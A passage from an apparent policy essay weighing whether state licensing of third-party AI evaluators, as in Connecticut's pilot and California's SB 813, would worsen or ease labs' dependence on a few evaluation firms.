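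PCAOB-style inspections would check for poor work, and a DORA-style register would show which evaluators many labs depended on. The evaluation field is small enough that one public body could probably run both.

### Would licensing deepen the dependence?

Licensing could make the field more concentrated. Connecticut's limit of five verifiers is reasonable for a pilot, but a permanent limit would keep new firms out even if they were better than the licensed ones. Applications also take time and money, which Accenture can spare more easily than a new nonprofit. If a law required every large lab to choose from a short list, labs would probably share verifiers more than they do now.

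A licence may also lead people to scrutinise a verifier's results less, as happened with the government-designated credit rating agencies. A customer might assume that the state had checked a licensed verifier's tests, when it had checked only the firm's staff and finances.

California and Illinois both try to avoid duplicate audits. California's agency must try to accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. Illinois will let developers comply through equivalent federal rules if those rules include audits that are at least as strict. These provisions save labs and auditors a lot of work, but they also allow one mistaken audit to satisfy several governments.

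However, licensing could help new evaluators gain labs' trust. Labs are reluctant to give an unknown firm a model with its safeguards off. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body check an IVO's physical security and cybersecurity, and revoke its designation if it mishandles confidential information. A small firm that passed could offer labs better evidence of its security than its own assurances. Hurel and colleagues also see the lack of common security standards as a reason labs restrict access.

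The effect on concentration therefore depends on how a government designs the licence. A register that any qualified firm can join, like California's, should increase concentration little, while a short list of firms that labs are legally required to use could increase it a lot.

Even if California licensed many verifiers, they could all hire Irregular for their hacking tests. SB 813 requires applicants to list the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use. California's agency could compare those lists to see how much the applicants have in common, though the bill does not require this.
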